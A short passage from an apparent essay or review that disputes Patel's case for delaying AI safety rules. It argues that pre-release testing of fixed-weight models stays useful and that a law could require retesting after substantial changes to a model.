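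Patel concludes that governments should not fix safety rules now, because rules written around a release date could soon be outdated. That is a good argument against relying on the release date alone, but it does not justify delaying all rules. Leading models still have fixed weights when released, so testing them beforehand remains useful. A law could also require new tests after any substantial change to a model, whether an engineer or the model itself made it.
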